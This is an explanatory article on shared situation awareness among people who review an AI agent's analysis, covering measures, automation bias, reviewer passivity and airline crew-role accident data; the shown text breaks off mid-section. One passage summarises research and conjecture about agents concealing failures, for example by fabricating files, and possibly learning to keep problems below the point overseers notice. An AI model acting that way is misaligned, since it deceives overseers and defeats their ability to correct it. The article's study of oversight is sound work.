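# Shared situation awareness among human reviewers when an AI system leads the analysis

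## What shared situation awareness is and how it is measured

Situation awareness is what a person knows at a given moment about a changing situation in which they have to act. Fighter pilots used the phrase before researchers did. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with complex machines, formally defined it in 1988, and most researchers still start from her definition. Her definition has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The early studies came largely from aviation, but researchers have since studied situation awareness in other fields. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews and counted 38 tools for measuring it. Researchers had used 26 of them on healthcare staff and nine on pilots.

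Shared situation awareness is the degree to which team members hold the same correct picture of the things that several of them need to know. The concept now also applies to teams in which an AI system does most of an analysis and a few people check the result. If these reviewers all read the same AI-written account, they may stop looking into the case themselves and stop comparing notes, and then nobody can tell if the account is wrong. Whether reviewers actually behave this way has to be tested, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what to measure.

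### One person, a team, a system

In an invented example, an online shop's payment system rejects every card for forty minutes one evening. The company assigns the investigation to an AI agent, which is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools. The agent searches the logs, compares them with the day's software changes and writes a report that identifies an expired security certificate as the cause. A security certificate is a digital document that one server uses to prove its identity to another. A database engineer, a network engineer and the manager on duty must all check the report before the company acts on it.

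The report is wrong. A certificate did expire, but on a server that carried no payments. The failure came from an update released that afternoon, which opened more connections than the database accepts.

Perception is noticing that open connections reached their limit in the same minute that payments began to fail. Comprehension is realising that the payment software could therefore no longer reach its data. Projection is expecting that a new certificate will not help and that card payments will fail again at the next busy hour.

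Endsley's work defines two kinds of situation awareness for groups, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of research needs by a committee of the US science academies, adopts both definitions. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every team member has the awareness that his or her own job requires. The network engineer needs to know the state of the certificates, and the manager needs to know what the proposed repair will and will not fix. Team awareness fails if the network engineer has noticed that the expired certificate sat on an idle server but the manager who must approve the repair has not heard about it. Shared situation awareness covers only the overlap between jobs, which in this case includes when the failure began, what caused it and what the repair will change. The three reviewers do not need to share everything else, and trying to would overload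 them with details of each other's jobs.

A rival school, which includes the human-factors researchers Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon, holds that awareness belongs to the whole working system of people, tools and displays rather than to individuals, and arises as information passes between them. This is usually called distributed situation awareness. The article *Is it really better to share* frames the dispute as whether team members have the same picture or different but compatible ones. In the payment failure, the database engineer focuses on connection counts, the manager focuses on customers and deadlines, and a dashboard holds figures that neither has memorised. Stanton and Salmon don't consider this a defect as long as the parts are compatible and each person gets the information they need in time.

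The two schools would judge the same reviewer differently. A reviewer who leaves the timeline of the failure with the agent and looks it up when needed would do badly on a memory test, but has lost little on the distributed view. A sceptic should reply that this is not very reassuring, because the agent has put a wrong cause into the system. Three views that all rest on its certificate explanation can be compatible and still be wrong, so somebody has to hold information that conflicts with it.

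Some critics reject both accounts. Moens and colleagues quote one who called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". The reasoning can also become circular if researchers explain an operator's error by a loss of awareness and then cite the error as proof of that loss. The only way to avoid this is to measure awareness separately from errors.

None of these definitions depends on how a person came to understand the situation. A manager who copies the right cause out of a report has the same awareness at that moment as one who works it out from the logs, and the difference between them shows only when the report is wrong. Active awareness here means awareness a reviewer builds by searching, checking and asking, rather than by adopting a finished account. This is a working definition, and "active shared situation awareness" is not an established measure.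 Evidence about it has to come partly from what reviewers do, such as which logs they open and what they ask each other, because a correct answer looks the same however the reviewer reached it.

### Advising and leading

An AI system leads an analysis when it frames the problem, gathers the evidence and proposes a conclusion for people to review, as the payment agent did. A system that only advises answers a question that a person has framed. For example, the database engineer might suspect the afternoon's update and ask an AI tool to list what the update changed.

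Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, distinguishes working arrangements by who sets the question, who comes up with the options and the objections to them, who can change the course of the work, who makes the decision and who answers for it afterwards. He calls the arrangement a "Centaur" when people direct the work and AI contributes to it, and a "Minotaur" when AI drives the work while people supervise, handle exceptions or keep a formal power to override. Because a manager's signature can close either kind of process, an organisation can drift from Centaur to Minotaur with its job titles and approval forms unchanged, and its leaders can go on trusting oversight that has become ceremonial. The framework is conceptual and Jadad presents no data, so it can help identify this drift but not show how often it occurs.

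Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, apply Endsley's levels to AI agents and raise a more specific concern. The theory of team awareness assumes that talking, cross-checking and updating will give people a common understanding and maintain it. But an agent may revise its plan midway, write fluent explanations based on little evidence and behave differently after a software change. The researchers argue that repeated updating can then widen the differences in understanding it should correct, and that shared awareness can coexist with a substantive loss of oversight. This argument is also theoretical and concerns one person working with one agent, so a panel of three reviewers may behave differently.

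Older research on automation supplies four distinct terms for what reviewers do when a machine has done the work. Deference means adopting another source's judgement without an independent check. It can be justified, as when the manager has good reason to take the network engineer's word on certificates. Automation bias means using an automated aid's output as a substitute for one's own search and checking. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not point it out, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it. Nobody looking at the update because it is not in the report is an omission error. A reviewer approving the new certificate with the idle server's status open on the screen is a commission error. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has so far been reliable, as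 when the network engineer skims the fifty-first report after fifty sound ones. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in noticing a fault and taking over after automation has done the work, partly because they were not engaged in it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People concerned about reviewers when an AI system leads the analysis usually worry that each reviewer knows less about the case, that all the reviewers get their understanding of it from one source, and that the team catches fewer errors. One of these problems can occur without the others.

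The manager may learn more from ten minutes with a good report than from an evening in the logs. Individual knowledge then rises, while all three reviewers' pictures of the situation come to depend on the agent. Or the reviewers may know less than if they had investigated themselves, yet let fewer mistakes through because the agent makes fewer than they did. Three people working separately from the raw logs may also form independent pictures that are all poor.

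Researchers cannot tell from a count of missed errors whether the reviewers' knowledge declined, or from separate tests of each reviewer's knowledge whether their answers have a common origin. Much of the research on people and automation supports only one of the three claims, and which one depends largely on the measure used.

### Asking people what they know

The National Academies described research on objective measures of team and shared awareness as well developed. Four years later, however, Moens and colleagues found only limited evidence of validity and reliability for most of the 38 measurement tools.

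They recommend Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) as the best current practice. The researcher freezes a simulated task at moments the participants cannot predict, hides their displays, asks questions at all three levels of situation awareness, and marks the answers against the true state of the simulation. In the flight-simulator experiment of *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 written questions in six batches, turning to the right so that they could not see the instruments. With the payment reviewers, a researcher would take the report and the logs off the screen and ask when the failure began, which component ran out of capacity, and what will happen at the next busy hour if the company only renews the certificate.

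SAGAT has the strongest record of any measure. Moens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which it detected an expected difference between experimental conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that had used it as intended. The evidence that awareness predicts performance is more contested. The National Academies cite 47 studies in which it did, but that count comes from Endsley's own meta-analysis. Critics have objected that the analysis kept only statistically significant positive correlations, which would guarantee a positive result.

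SAGAT requires a task that can be paused, which is a serious limit in a real cockpit but a minor one for people reading a report. A bigger drawback here is that it tests what people can recall with the screen blank, so a reviewer who knows exactly where to look but has memorised nothing scores badly. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the reviewer found the fact independently or read it in the agent's summary.

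What SAGAT measures also depends on the questions chosen. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* used eight SAGAT questions for each condition of a search-and-rescue task, all about the behaviour of the participants' robot teammate. This is a sensible way to measure awareness of the machine, but the payment reviewers could answer every question about what the agent did and still not know why the payments failed.

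The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks questions one at a time while the task continues and the displays stay visible. Participants can wait until they are ready to answer, and the researcher records both the accuracy and the speed of each response. This suits work in which knowing where to find a fact is part of knowing it. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM had a sensitivity of 64%, lower than SAGAT's, and that its scores tended to vary with workload. SPAM's questions harmed performance or increased workload in six of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies that looked for such harm from SAGAT found it. SPAM is a particularly weak test of awareness when reviewers have an AI-written report open, because they can read the answers from it, including wrong ones.

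Self-rating is the easiest method to use. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness on a scale after the task. Most of the studies that compared SART with the question-based tests found no significant correlation. Moens and colleagues repeat the explanation that self-ratings follow confidence and workload, and add that people who have just succeeded tend to rate their awareness more favourably. People also cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they are unaware of. A fluent report could raise all three reviewers' ratings even if none of them had learned the cause of the failure. SART is therefore close to useless as evidence of what reviewers know when an AI system leads the analysis, though it may be quite good evidence of misplaced confidence when compared with test scores.

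### Agreement can rise while awareness falls

To measure shared awareness, a researcher has to compare individual answers person by person, but some published scores leave out this step. *Multiteam Systems Handling Time-Sensitive Targets*, an experiment with military decision teams, used the average of the members' individual scores as the team's shared awareness. An average doesn't show how much the members' knowledge overlaps, because two reviewers who each know seven of ten facts average seven whether they know the same seven or have only four in common.

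Counting agreements does not work either, because two people can agree on a wrong answer. When two people answer the same question, there are five possible outcomes: both are right, only one is right (which can happen two ways), both are wrong with different answers, or both are wrong with the same answer. Jones and Endsley (2002), who set out this list, called the last outcome inaccurate but shared awareness. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, hold that awareness is truly shared only if it is also accurate. This stricter definition is the right one for reviewers, as an invented ten-question test shows. The database engineer and the network engineer take the test twice, once after looking into the payment failure on their own and once after following the agent's report.

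| Outcome for the pair | After their own investigation | After following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, correct | 7 | 6 |
| Same answer, wrong | 0 | 3 |
| Different answers | 3 | 1 |
| Total agreement | 7 | 9 |

Agreement rises from 7 to 9, but correct shared awareness falls from 7 to 6. Someone who scored the pair only by agreement would wrongly conclude that the agent had improved their shared awareness.

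The lost disagreements deserve as much attention as the lost correct answer. On the three questions where the engineers first differed, at least one of them was wrong, which gave them a reason to recheck the logs. If one of them was right each time, the pair knew all ten answers between them. After following the agent, they know at most seven, and comparing their answers would not reveal the three mistakes they share.

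Saner and colleagues tried to build accuracy into a score with real teams. They studied 17 people, mostly from the armed services, in a simulated rescue exercise, stopped the exercise 15 times for seven SAGAT questions, and compared all 136 possible pairs. The first question asked how many incidents the participant knew of. A person who reported four when there were three had imagined one, an error of a third, so the researchers multiplied that person's score on the other questions by 0.67. For each pair and each question they calculated similarity as

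1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions that the two people got right. They then averaged the results and reduced them for errors in the number of incidents. Their analysis suggested that scores without such corrections overestimate awareness.

The formula is also limited because it compares people's scores rather than their beliefs. Two people who each get a fifth of a question right count as perfectly similar, even if they got different parts right. To find out whether reviewers have adopted an AI system's mistakes, a researcher needs their actual answers, especially the wrong ones.

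### Watching what a team does

Other measures are based on what the team does. Gorman, Cooke and Winner, in *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, asked what it could mean for a team to be aware of a critical change when dozens or even thousands of people each see only part of the situation. They define team awareness as coordinated perception and coordinated action. In the corresponding test, Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST), the researcher introduces an unexpected obstacle, such as a broken communication link, and records who noticed it, who told whom, and whether the team got round it together. For the payment reviewers, the obstacle might be a second fault that appears while they are still discussing the first.

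CAST measures whether knowledge reaches the person who has to act, which no questionnaire can do. It misses whatever members know that the obstacle does not call for, and a team can overcome the obstacle because one member is alert, even if the others are passive. The scoping review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (2026) reports that teams of people and autonomous agents score significantly lower on CAST than all-human teams, and attributes this to agents that failed to anticipate what their teammates needed. This finding concerns machines that coordinate badly as team members, so it provides little evidence about people who defer to a machine in the lead.

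Researchers can also count how often team members offer information and how often they ask for it. Ouverson, Ostrander and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Communication, Team Situational Awareness, and Feedback*, had 37 teams of three carry out a simulated surveillance task. They measured communication by recording the keys that members pressed to pass on information, and tested team awareness separately with a quiz. Measuring the two separately was wise because communication is only loosely related to awareness. Earlier research reviewed in the paper suggests that teams with shared experience need to communicate less about the task. If the payment reviewers send fewer messages once the agent arrives, they may have stopped comparing their understanding of the situation, or they may have worked together for years. Counts also leave out the content of messages, and three people can exchange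 dozens that all repeat the agent's conclusion.

Eye tracking continuously records where people look without interrupting them. Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, report that eye movements are the bodily signal most reliably associated with direct tests of awareness, but note that samples were often small, sometimes below 20 people. Moens and colleagues give less encouraging figures. Of ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation with any eye measure. Looking at information amounts, at most, to perceiving it. A recording that shows the database engineer never opened the connection log is strong evidence of a missing check, but a manager who looked at the log for a full minute may still have understood nothing.

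Of the available measures, planting errors comes closest to what an organisation cares about. The researcher puts a known mistake into the AI system's output and counts how many reviewers, or how many teams, find it. The result bears directly on the claim that teams catch fewer errors, but it is a weak stand-in for awareness. Moens and colleagues call it erroneous to assume that awareness directly causes performance. A reviewer can find a mistake by working down a checklist without understanding the case, or miss one out of haste despite understanding the case well. The result also depends on which mistakes the researcher plants. People who expect a trap probably search harder than people on an ordinary working day, so a laboratory catch rate may overstate how many errors reviewers catch at work.

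With a small change in design, though, a planted error can also show where a belief came from. Suppose that payments began to fail at 18:04 and the researcher changes the time in the agent's report to 18:14. If the reviewers then answer without conferring, each "18:14" very likely came from the report, while a reviewer who answers "18:04" has looked somewhere else. The usual awareness scores would record only that the first answer is wrong and the second is right, but testing the claim that all the reviewers' pictures of the situation come from one source requires knowing where their answers came from.

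## Why following one source could make reviewers passive, and when following is reasonable

Most of the theory about why people stop checking things themselves comes from control rooms and cockpits, where engineers automated routine work and kept people on to monitor it. Not all of it applies to reviewers who read an AI system's report. Nearly all of it concerns individuals, but reviewers in a group can also make each other passive. Passivity is not always a fault, since following a good system without checking may be sensible.

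### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much of the job as they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An operator who has spent months monitoring an automated plant may handle it like a beginner when it breaks down, which is when expertise matters most. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall the less often people use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

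The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly at an automated plant has had no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Watching fails for a different reason, which is that people lose attention. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not attend to a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Having the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers might fill in an approval form just as inattentively.

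Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it does the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, faster and by more exact criteria, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

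The payment failure from the earlier example has most of these features. The company uses the agent because it can search more logs than three people could read in an evening. The database engineer may not have diagnosed a failure by hand for a year, and opens the report with no sense of what the system was doing at six o'clock. The half-hour limit matters less here, because a reviewer can read the report in ten minutes and doesn't have to watch a dial continuously. Reviewers also often have more time than a plant operator, so they can check the analysis, though doing so takes a lot of work. Experiments support the limits on vigilance and the fading of skills. It is plausible that people who read finished reports lose their skills in the same way, but Bainbridge did not test this.

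### Three ways out of the loop

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) gives three reasons why people lose awareness when automation does the work: they monitor less vigilantly, process information passively, and receive different feedback.

Less vigilant monitoring includes both complacency and the fatigue of Bainbridge's operator. Passive processing is the reason most relevant to reviewers. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a "passive information processor" as someone who observes what another person or a computer does, tries to understand it, and accepts or rejects it. A passive processor scans the same information as an active operator but does none of the planning, deciding or carrying out, and so, they argue, understands the process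 less well when it is time to step in.

Their scale of automation helps classify an AI system that leads the analysis. It divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigns each function to the person, the computer or both. At the level called "Rigid System", both monitor, the computer generates the options, the person can only choose among them, and the computer implements the choice. The payment reviewers are in roughly this position, or a worse one, because the agent has offered a single explanation that they can only accept or reject.

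Changed feedback means that automation removes or hides signals that people used to get from doing the work. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can disguise a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the design researcher Donald Norman argued that automation itself does no harm, and that operators struggle mostly because designers give them too little feedback and interaction to follow what the equipment is doing. AI agents often create the opposite problem. An agent can produce pages of reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and a reviewer can miss a warning sign in that much text as easily as when a machine gives no feedback at all.

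The best remedy depends on which of the three reasons contributes most. Shorter sessions would help people tired from monitoring, and better displays would help people who lack feedback. Neither would do much about passive processing, because people would still be reading an account, however clear it was. Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was "most likely responsible" for the lower awareness they found in an experiment with a navigation aid. However, they inferred this cause, and the people in their experiment worked alone.

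### Trust and competing work

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed complacency and automation bias largely to where people direct their attention when they have several things to do, and not necessarily to laziness.

The process can begin reasonably. The network engineer has six other jobs waiting and no recent complaint about the payment agent, so the engineer skims its latest report and knows less about the case. Usually the report is right and nothing goes wrong, so the engineer concludes that skimming is safe and gives the next report even less attention. Noticing a failure can break the cycle by lowering the engineer's trust, but someone who is barely looking will notice fewer failures.

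In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, complacency appeared mainly when people had other tasks competing for their attention. The full cycle, in which each good outcome reduces the attention given to the next case, is a model built from several lines of research. The National Academies committee observed that organisations often automate a task so that people can do something else, so reviewers' competing work is usually intended. The committee also warned that making an AI system more transparent helps only once a person is paying attention to it. A company that buys an agent to free its engineers for other work, and then relies on the same engineers to review carefully, is counting on attention it has already assigned elsewhere.

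### How reviewers affect each other

Adding reviewers may provide less protection than expected, because people behave differently when others share the job. Social loafing is putting in less effort when others share responsibility for the same task, as when an engineer checks the logs half-heartedly because two colleagues will also check them. Diffusion of responsibility is feeling less obliged to act at all because somebody else could, as when an engineer never opens the logs because he assumes the manager has. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated diffusion of responsibility in the 1960s with staged emergencies, in which people were less likely to seek help if they believed that others had heard the same cry.

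Both effects are well established among people, but it is less certain whether an AI system triggers them. Even a reviewer working alone might leave the checking to the agent, as if it were a colleague who had already done it. This is a conjecture that needs to be tested experimentally.

Reluctance to challenge a high-status source is different because it can silence a person who has found the error. An agent has no rank, but it can gain some authority from a good record, the managers who chose it and its confident prose. A reviewer can approve the report with one click, while one who objects may have to offer another explanation for the failure, with evidence, while the shop is still losing sales. That extra work might keep someone with a vague doubt quiet even if they don't see the agent as an authority.

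Copying makes approvals weaker evidence that a report is correct. Suppose that one report in ten is wrong, that a reviewer who checks detects half of the wrong ones, and that nobody rejects a correct one. If three reviewers check independently and all approve, the chance that the report is wrong falls from 10% to about 1.4%. If one checks and the other two follow that reviewer, it falls only to about 5.3%. If all three repeat the agent's conclusion without checking, it stays at 10%. The approval form has three signatures in every case, so a director who counts signatures would assume three independent checks even when there was only one or none.

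A second invented calculation shows how many errors a team catches. Each of three reviewers detects an error half the time if they check, and never if they don't.

| How the reviewers behave | Each reviewer checks | Each reviewer catches | Nobody checks | Team catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three always check, independently | 100% | 50% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Each checks with a chance of 0.4, independently | 40% | 20% | 21.6% | 48.8% |
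| All check together or not at all, with a chance of 0.4 | 40% | 20% | 60% | 35% |

If all three reviewers always check, the chance that they all miss an error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the team catches 87.5% of errors. If each independently checks 40% of the time, each catches 20% of errors and misses 80%. The chance that all three miss an error is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the team catches 48.8%. If all three check together 40% of the time and none check otherwise, the team catches 0.4 × 87.5%, or 35%.

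In both of the last two cases, each reviewer checks 40% of reports and catches 20% of errors, so a manager who examined the three reviewers one by one couldn't tell whether they check independently or together. The manager would have to compare their records for the same reports. A given pair of reviewers would both catch the same error 4% of the time if they checked independently, and 10% of the time if they checked together.

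The difference grows with the size of the team. A fourth reviewer would raise the catch rate from 48.8% to about 59% if everyone checked independently, but only from 35% to 37.5% if they all checked or relaxed together. Because nobody in the second team checks 60% of the time, adding more reviewers could never raise its catch rate above 40%.

When reviewers all read one report, they may well become more or less careful together, because a fluent explanation reassures them all and an odd sentence alerts them all. This is the worry about a leading AI system applied to a group, and the arithmetic shows only that the effect would be harmful if it occurred. The figures also assume that reviewers are no more likely to check a wrong report than a right one. If an odd sentence is a good sign of an error, checking together could be an advantage. The 87.5% is probably too high as well, because three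 reviewers who all look at the certificate and never at the database will miss the same errors, however diligently they work.

### The case for following

A person can follow a better-informed source without being careless. The argument for deferring to an AI system has three premises, and each can be true.

Following the AI system can be reasonable when it is more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose the payment agent finds the right cause in 95 of 100 cases, and the database engineer, working alone, finds it in 80. If only the final answer matters, and the engineer has to choose between the agent's answer and their own without further work, the agent's answer is the better choice.

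Another premise is that checking takes time that may have better uses. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes, one report in 20 is wrong, and a check finds half of the errors. A reviewer then finds one error in every 40 checks, which take about 13 hours. That is worthwhile if an error means another evening without card payments, but not if it means a wrong label in an internal archive. Checking can even make results worse. Bainbridge described a study by Ephrath in which a system performed less well with computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and had the extra work of checking the computer.

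The remaining premise is that a reviewer who overrides the system without better information adds errors. If the agent's mistakes are independent of the engineer's, then in the same 100 cases only the agent is right in 19 and only the engineer is right in four. An engineer who always insisted on his or her own answer would correct four errors and introduce 19.

This is a good argument against overriding the agent, but a weaker one against checking its conclusions. Those 23 disagreements include four of the agent's five errors, so an engineer who went back to the logs after each disagreement would have a short list of cases containing most of the errors. To get that list, however, the engineer must form an opinion on all 100 cases before adopting the agent's, which takes time. Whether that time is justified depends on how much harm the errors would do.

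In a team, deference that is reasonable for each reviewer can also lead to an unreasonable result. With the earlier figures, the first reviewer to check raises the chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points, the second by 25 and the third by 12.5. The third reviewer therefore has to make 160 checks, or about 53 hours' work, for each error that the other two would have missed, and may sensibly decide not to bother. But if all three assume that the other two are checking, nobody checks.

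### Where the case fails

The agent may be right about nearly every expired certificate and wrong about most faults of a kind new to it, and a reviewer who knows only the 95% average cannot tell which sort of case this is. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, used the term "automation conundrum" for a related problem, in which operators become less aware and less able to take over as a system becomes more reliable and robust. The National Academies report a similar "lumberjack effect", in which more automation gives better results when all is well and may give worse ones when it fails. Both statements summarise experiments with older automation, and they do not prove that deference is a mistake overall, since a long run of good results can outweigh a few bad failures. But the system's average accuracy is the wrong figure to rely on in a field where one failure can do more harm than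 years of saved time can offset.

The argument also fails for errors that only the reviewer could see. Suppose the network engineer moved all payments off the server with the expired certificate last week and nobody recorded the change. The engineer is right about the payments, and the agent's record in 100 other cases does not change that. A defender of deference can reply that the rule applies only when the reviewer has no better information, but people do not always know that they have it. The engineer may remember the move only when tracing a payment's path step by step, and someone who goes straight to the conclusion has no reason to do that. Following the rule properly therefore takes some active thinking about the case, which deference was supposed to make unnecessary.

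Somebody also has to establish that the system is accurate, and in many organisations the evidence is a log of the mistakes that reviewers found. Suppose that the agent writes 200 reports and 20 are wrong. The team that checks together 40% of the time will catch about seven of these, so the agent will appear to be 96.5% accurate when the true figure is 90%. If the reviewers relax and check only 10% of the time, they will catch fewer than two, and the agent will appear to be more than 99% accurate. Less checking therefore makes the agent look more accurate, which seems to justify checking even less.

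Some errors are soon discovered. If the company renews the certificate and card payments fail again the next evening, everyone will know that the report was wrong. Following the system is much safer in such work than when a wrong conclusion can go undiscovered for years, as it might in a credit decision or a background check. When errors stay hidden, reviewers have good grounds for trusting the system only if someone measures its accuracy independently, for example by investigating a random sample of cases from scratch.

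### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) updates Bainbridge's argument. In this position paper from August, two researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They mean that overseeing an agent demands attention, judgement and knowledge of the work, and that prolonged use of AI weakens all three.

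The paper cites some evidence for the early steps of its argument, including studies in which AI users lost skills, thought less critically or relied too much on the system. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct once it had passed its automated tests. These shortcuts are close to what a passive reviewer would do with an incident report. Other evidence is less direct. One study measured weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with an AI system, but that is a different task from checking someone else's work. The paper also relies on programmers' own descriptions of how dull supervision has become. Most of this evidence shows that using AI can weaken people's abilities, and it takes a further step to conclude, as the slogan does, that overseeing AI weakens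 them too.

The newer part of the argument is that training could make overseers more passive. Companies commonly train AI models on human feedback, and they often judge agents in use by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. An alert overseer might withhold approval of a doubtful plan, while a tired one might approve it because the explanation reads well. If the developer counts every approval as a success, whether or not the overseer examined the plan, training can begin to favour whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such output would make the next overseer less careful, and the cycle would repeat. This could happen without any developer intending it, because approval does not show that an action was correct or that somebody examined it.

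Mitchell and colleagues rightly call this loop "potential". There is evidence for its separate parts, since people do prefer agreeable and fluent systems and developers do train on human preferences. But the paper offers no case in which careless approvals from overseers made a later agent harder to oversee. The same caution applies to their suggestion that an agent could learn which failures people tend to miss and keep its problems below the point where people would notice them. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, but concealment alone doesn't show that an agent has learned from an overseer's habits.

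One of the three objections the paper considers is that the effects on thinking are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also say that reports of failing attention are increasing and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The comparison with search engines looks weak, but the reply does not settle how large the effects are or whether they last. That would require studies that follow the same overseers over time.

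Other critics say that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that reading an explanation takes the same attention and judgement that heavy use of AI may have weakened. Explanations can also be wrong, or can lead people to trust a system more than they should. They think no interface will cure the fatigue of a long session or give reviewers expertise they lack, so they propose changing working arrangements as well as software. This reply is fairly strong because it relies only on the familiar finding that people often skim explanations, and doesn't assume any lasting damage to their minds.

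The last objection, the most extreme case for deference, is that nobody will need to oversee AI systems once developers have trained them to do what people want. The researchers answer that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. They also doubt that training on human preferences can produce such systems, because the people who supply the preferences may themselves be approving carelessly. Another reason they give for doubt is that developers increasingly replace human feedback with AI-generated feedback, which leaves people with less power to correct a system. But relying less on human approvals in training also reduces the harm that careless approvals can do there.

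## Accident records: airline crews when the captain flies

Most airliners have two pilots. The captain is in command and is responsible for the safety of the flight, and the first officer, or co-pilot, is the junior pilot. On every flight, one is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the flight path, the aircraft's systems and the other pilot's actions, and has to speak up if something looks wrong. The two usually swap these roles from one flight to the next, but the captain stays in command in either role.

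When the captain flies, the first officer has to watch and challenge a superior, whereas the captain does the checking when the first officer flies. Beveridge, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Command and Control*, point out that leaders in other kinds of team do not regularly take active control as captains do. If the two arrangements were equally safe, accidents would divide between them in the same proportion as flights. Captains usually have more experience, so one might even expect fewer accidents when they fly.

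### Who was flying

Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents*, searched an international database for airliner accidents and incidents from 2000 to 2020. They left out events during taxiing, when the captain nearly always steers, and events with purely technical causes. They could tell who was flying in 841 of the remaining 2,293 events. Those 841 events killed 5,318 people.

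| | Captain flying | First officer flying | Captain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond repair | 163 | 41 | 79.9% |
| Serious incidents | 394 | 184 | 68.2% |
| Lesser incidents | 40 | 19 | 67.8% |
| All events | 597 | 244 | 71.0% |
| Deaths | 4,079 | 1,239 | 76.7% |

If captains fly half of all flights, an accident or incident was about 2.4 times as likely when the captain was flying. Equal risk would have produced about 420 events with each pilot flying. The excess appeared in every region of the world that the researchers examined. The deaths came from 72 fatal events with the captain flying and 18 with the first officer flying. These counts are a better basis for comparison than the number of deaths, because one crash can kill hundreds of people. The average fatal event killed about as many people whoever was flying.

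All of this depends on captains flying about half the time. Airlines don't publish a worldwide count, so Becker and Ayton relied on the custom of taking turns and tested it using collisions with birds and other wildlife. These collisions happen regardless of who is flying, so they should divide between captains and first officers as flights do. The captain was flying in 14 of the 30 cases they could classify. If captains flew 71% of flights, which would explain the whole difference, a count of 14 or fewer would occur less than 1% of the time. Thirty cases cannot rule out a share of 60%, however. At that share, flights with the captain at the controls would still be about 1.6 times as risky as the others.

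The count also depends on how the researchers treated changes of control. If a first officer bounced a landing and the captain took over and crashed, they recorded the captain as flying. In 107 events the captain had either taken the controls or used them at the same time as the first officer. When the researchers reassigned all of these to the first officer, the split narrowed to 490 events with the captain flying and 351 with the first officer flying. This goes too far in a few cases, where the captain had been flying from the start, but who had the controls at the start matters most to anyone deciding who should lead. On this count the difference would disappear if captains flew 58% of flights, which the bird-strike data do not rule out. The overall result is therefore less secure than the 71% suggests. The result for destroyed aircraft is probably more secure, because the difference there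 is much larger.

### Harder flights and missing records

Captains may also be more likely to fly when conditions are worse. Some airlines and authorities require the captain, rather than the first officer, to fly in very poor visibility or at difficult airports such as Aspen and Funchal, and captains can choose to handle bad-weather landings themselves.

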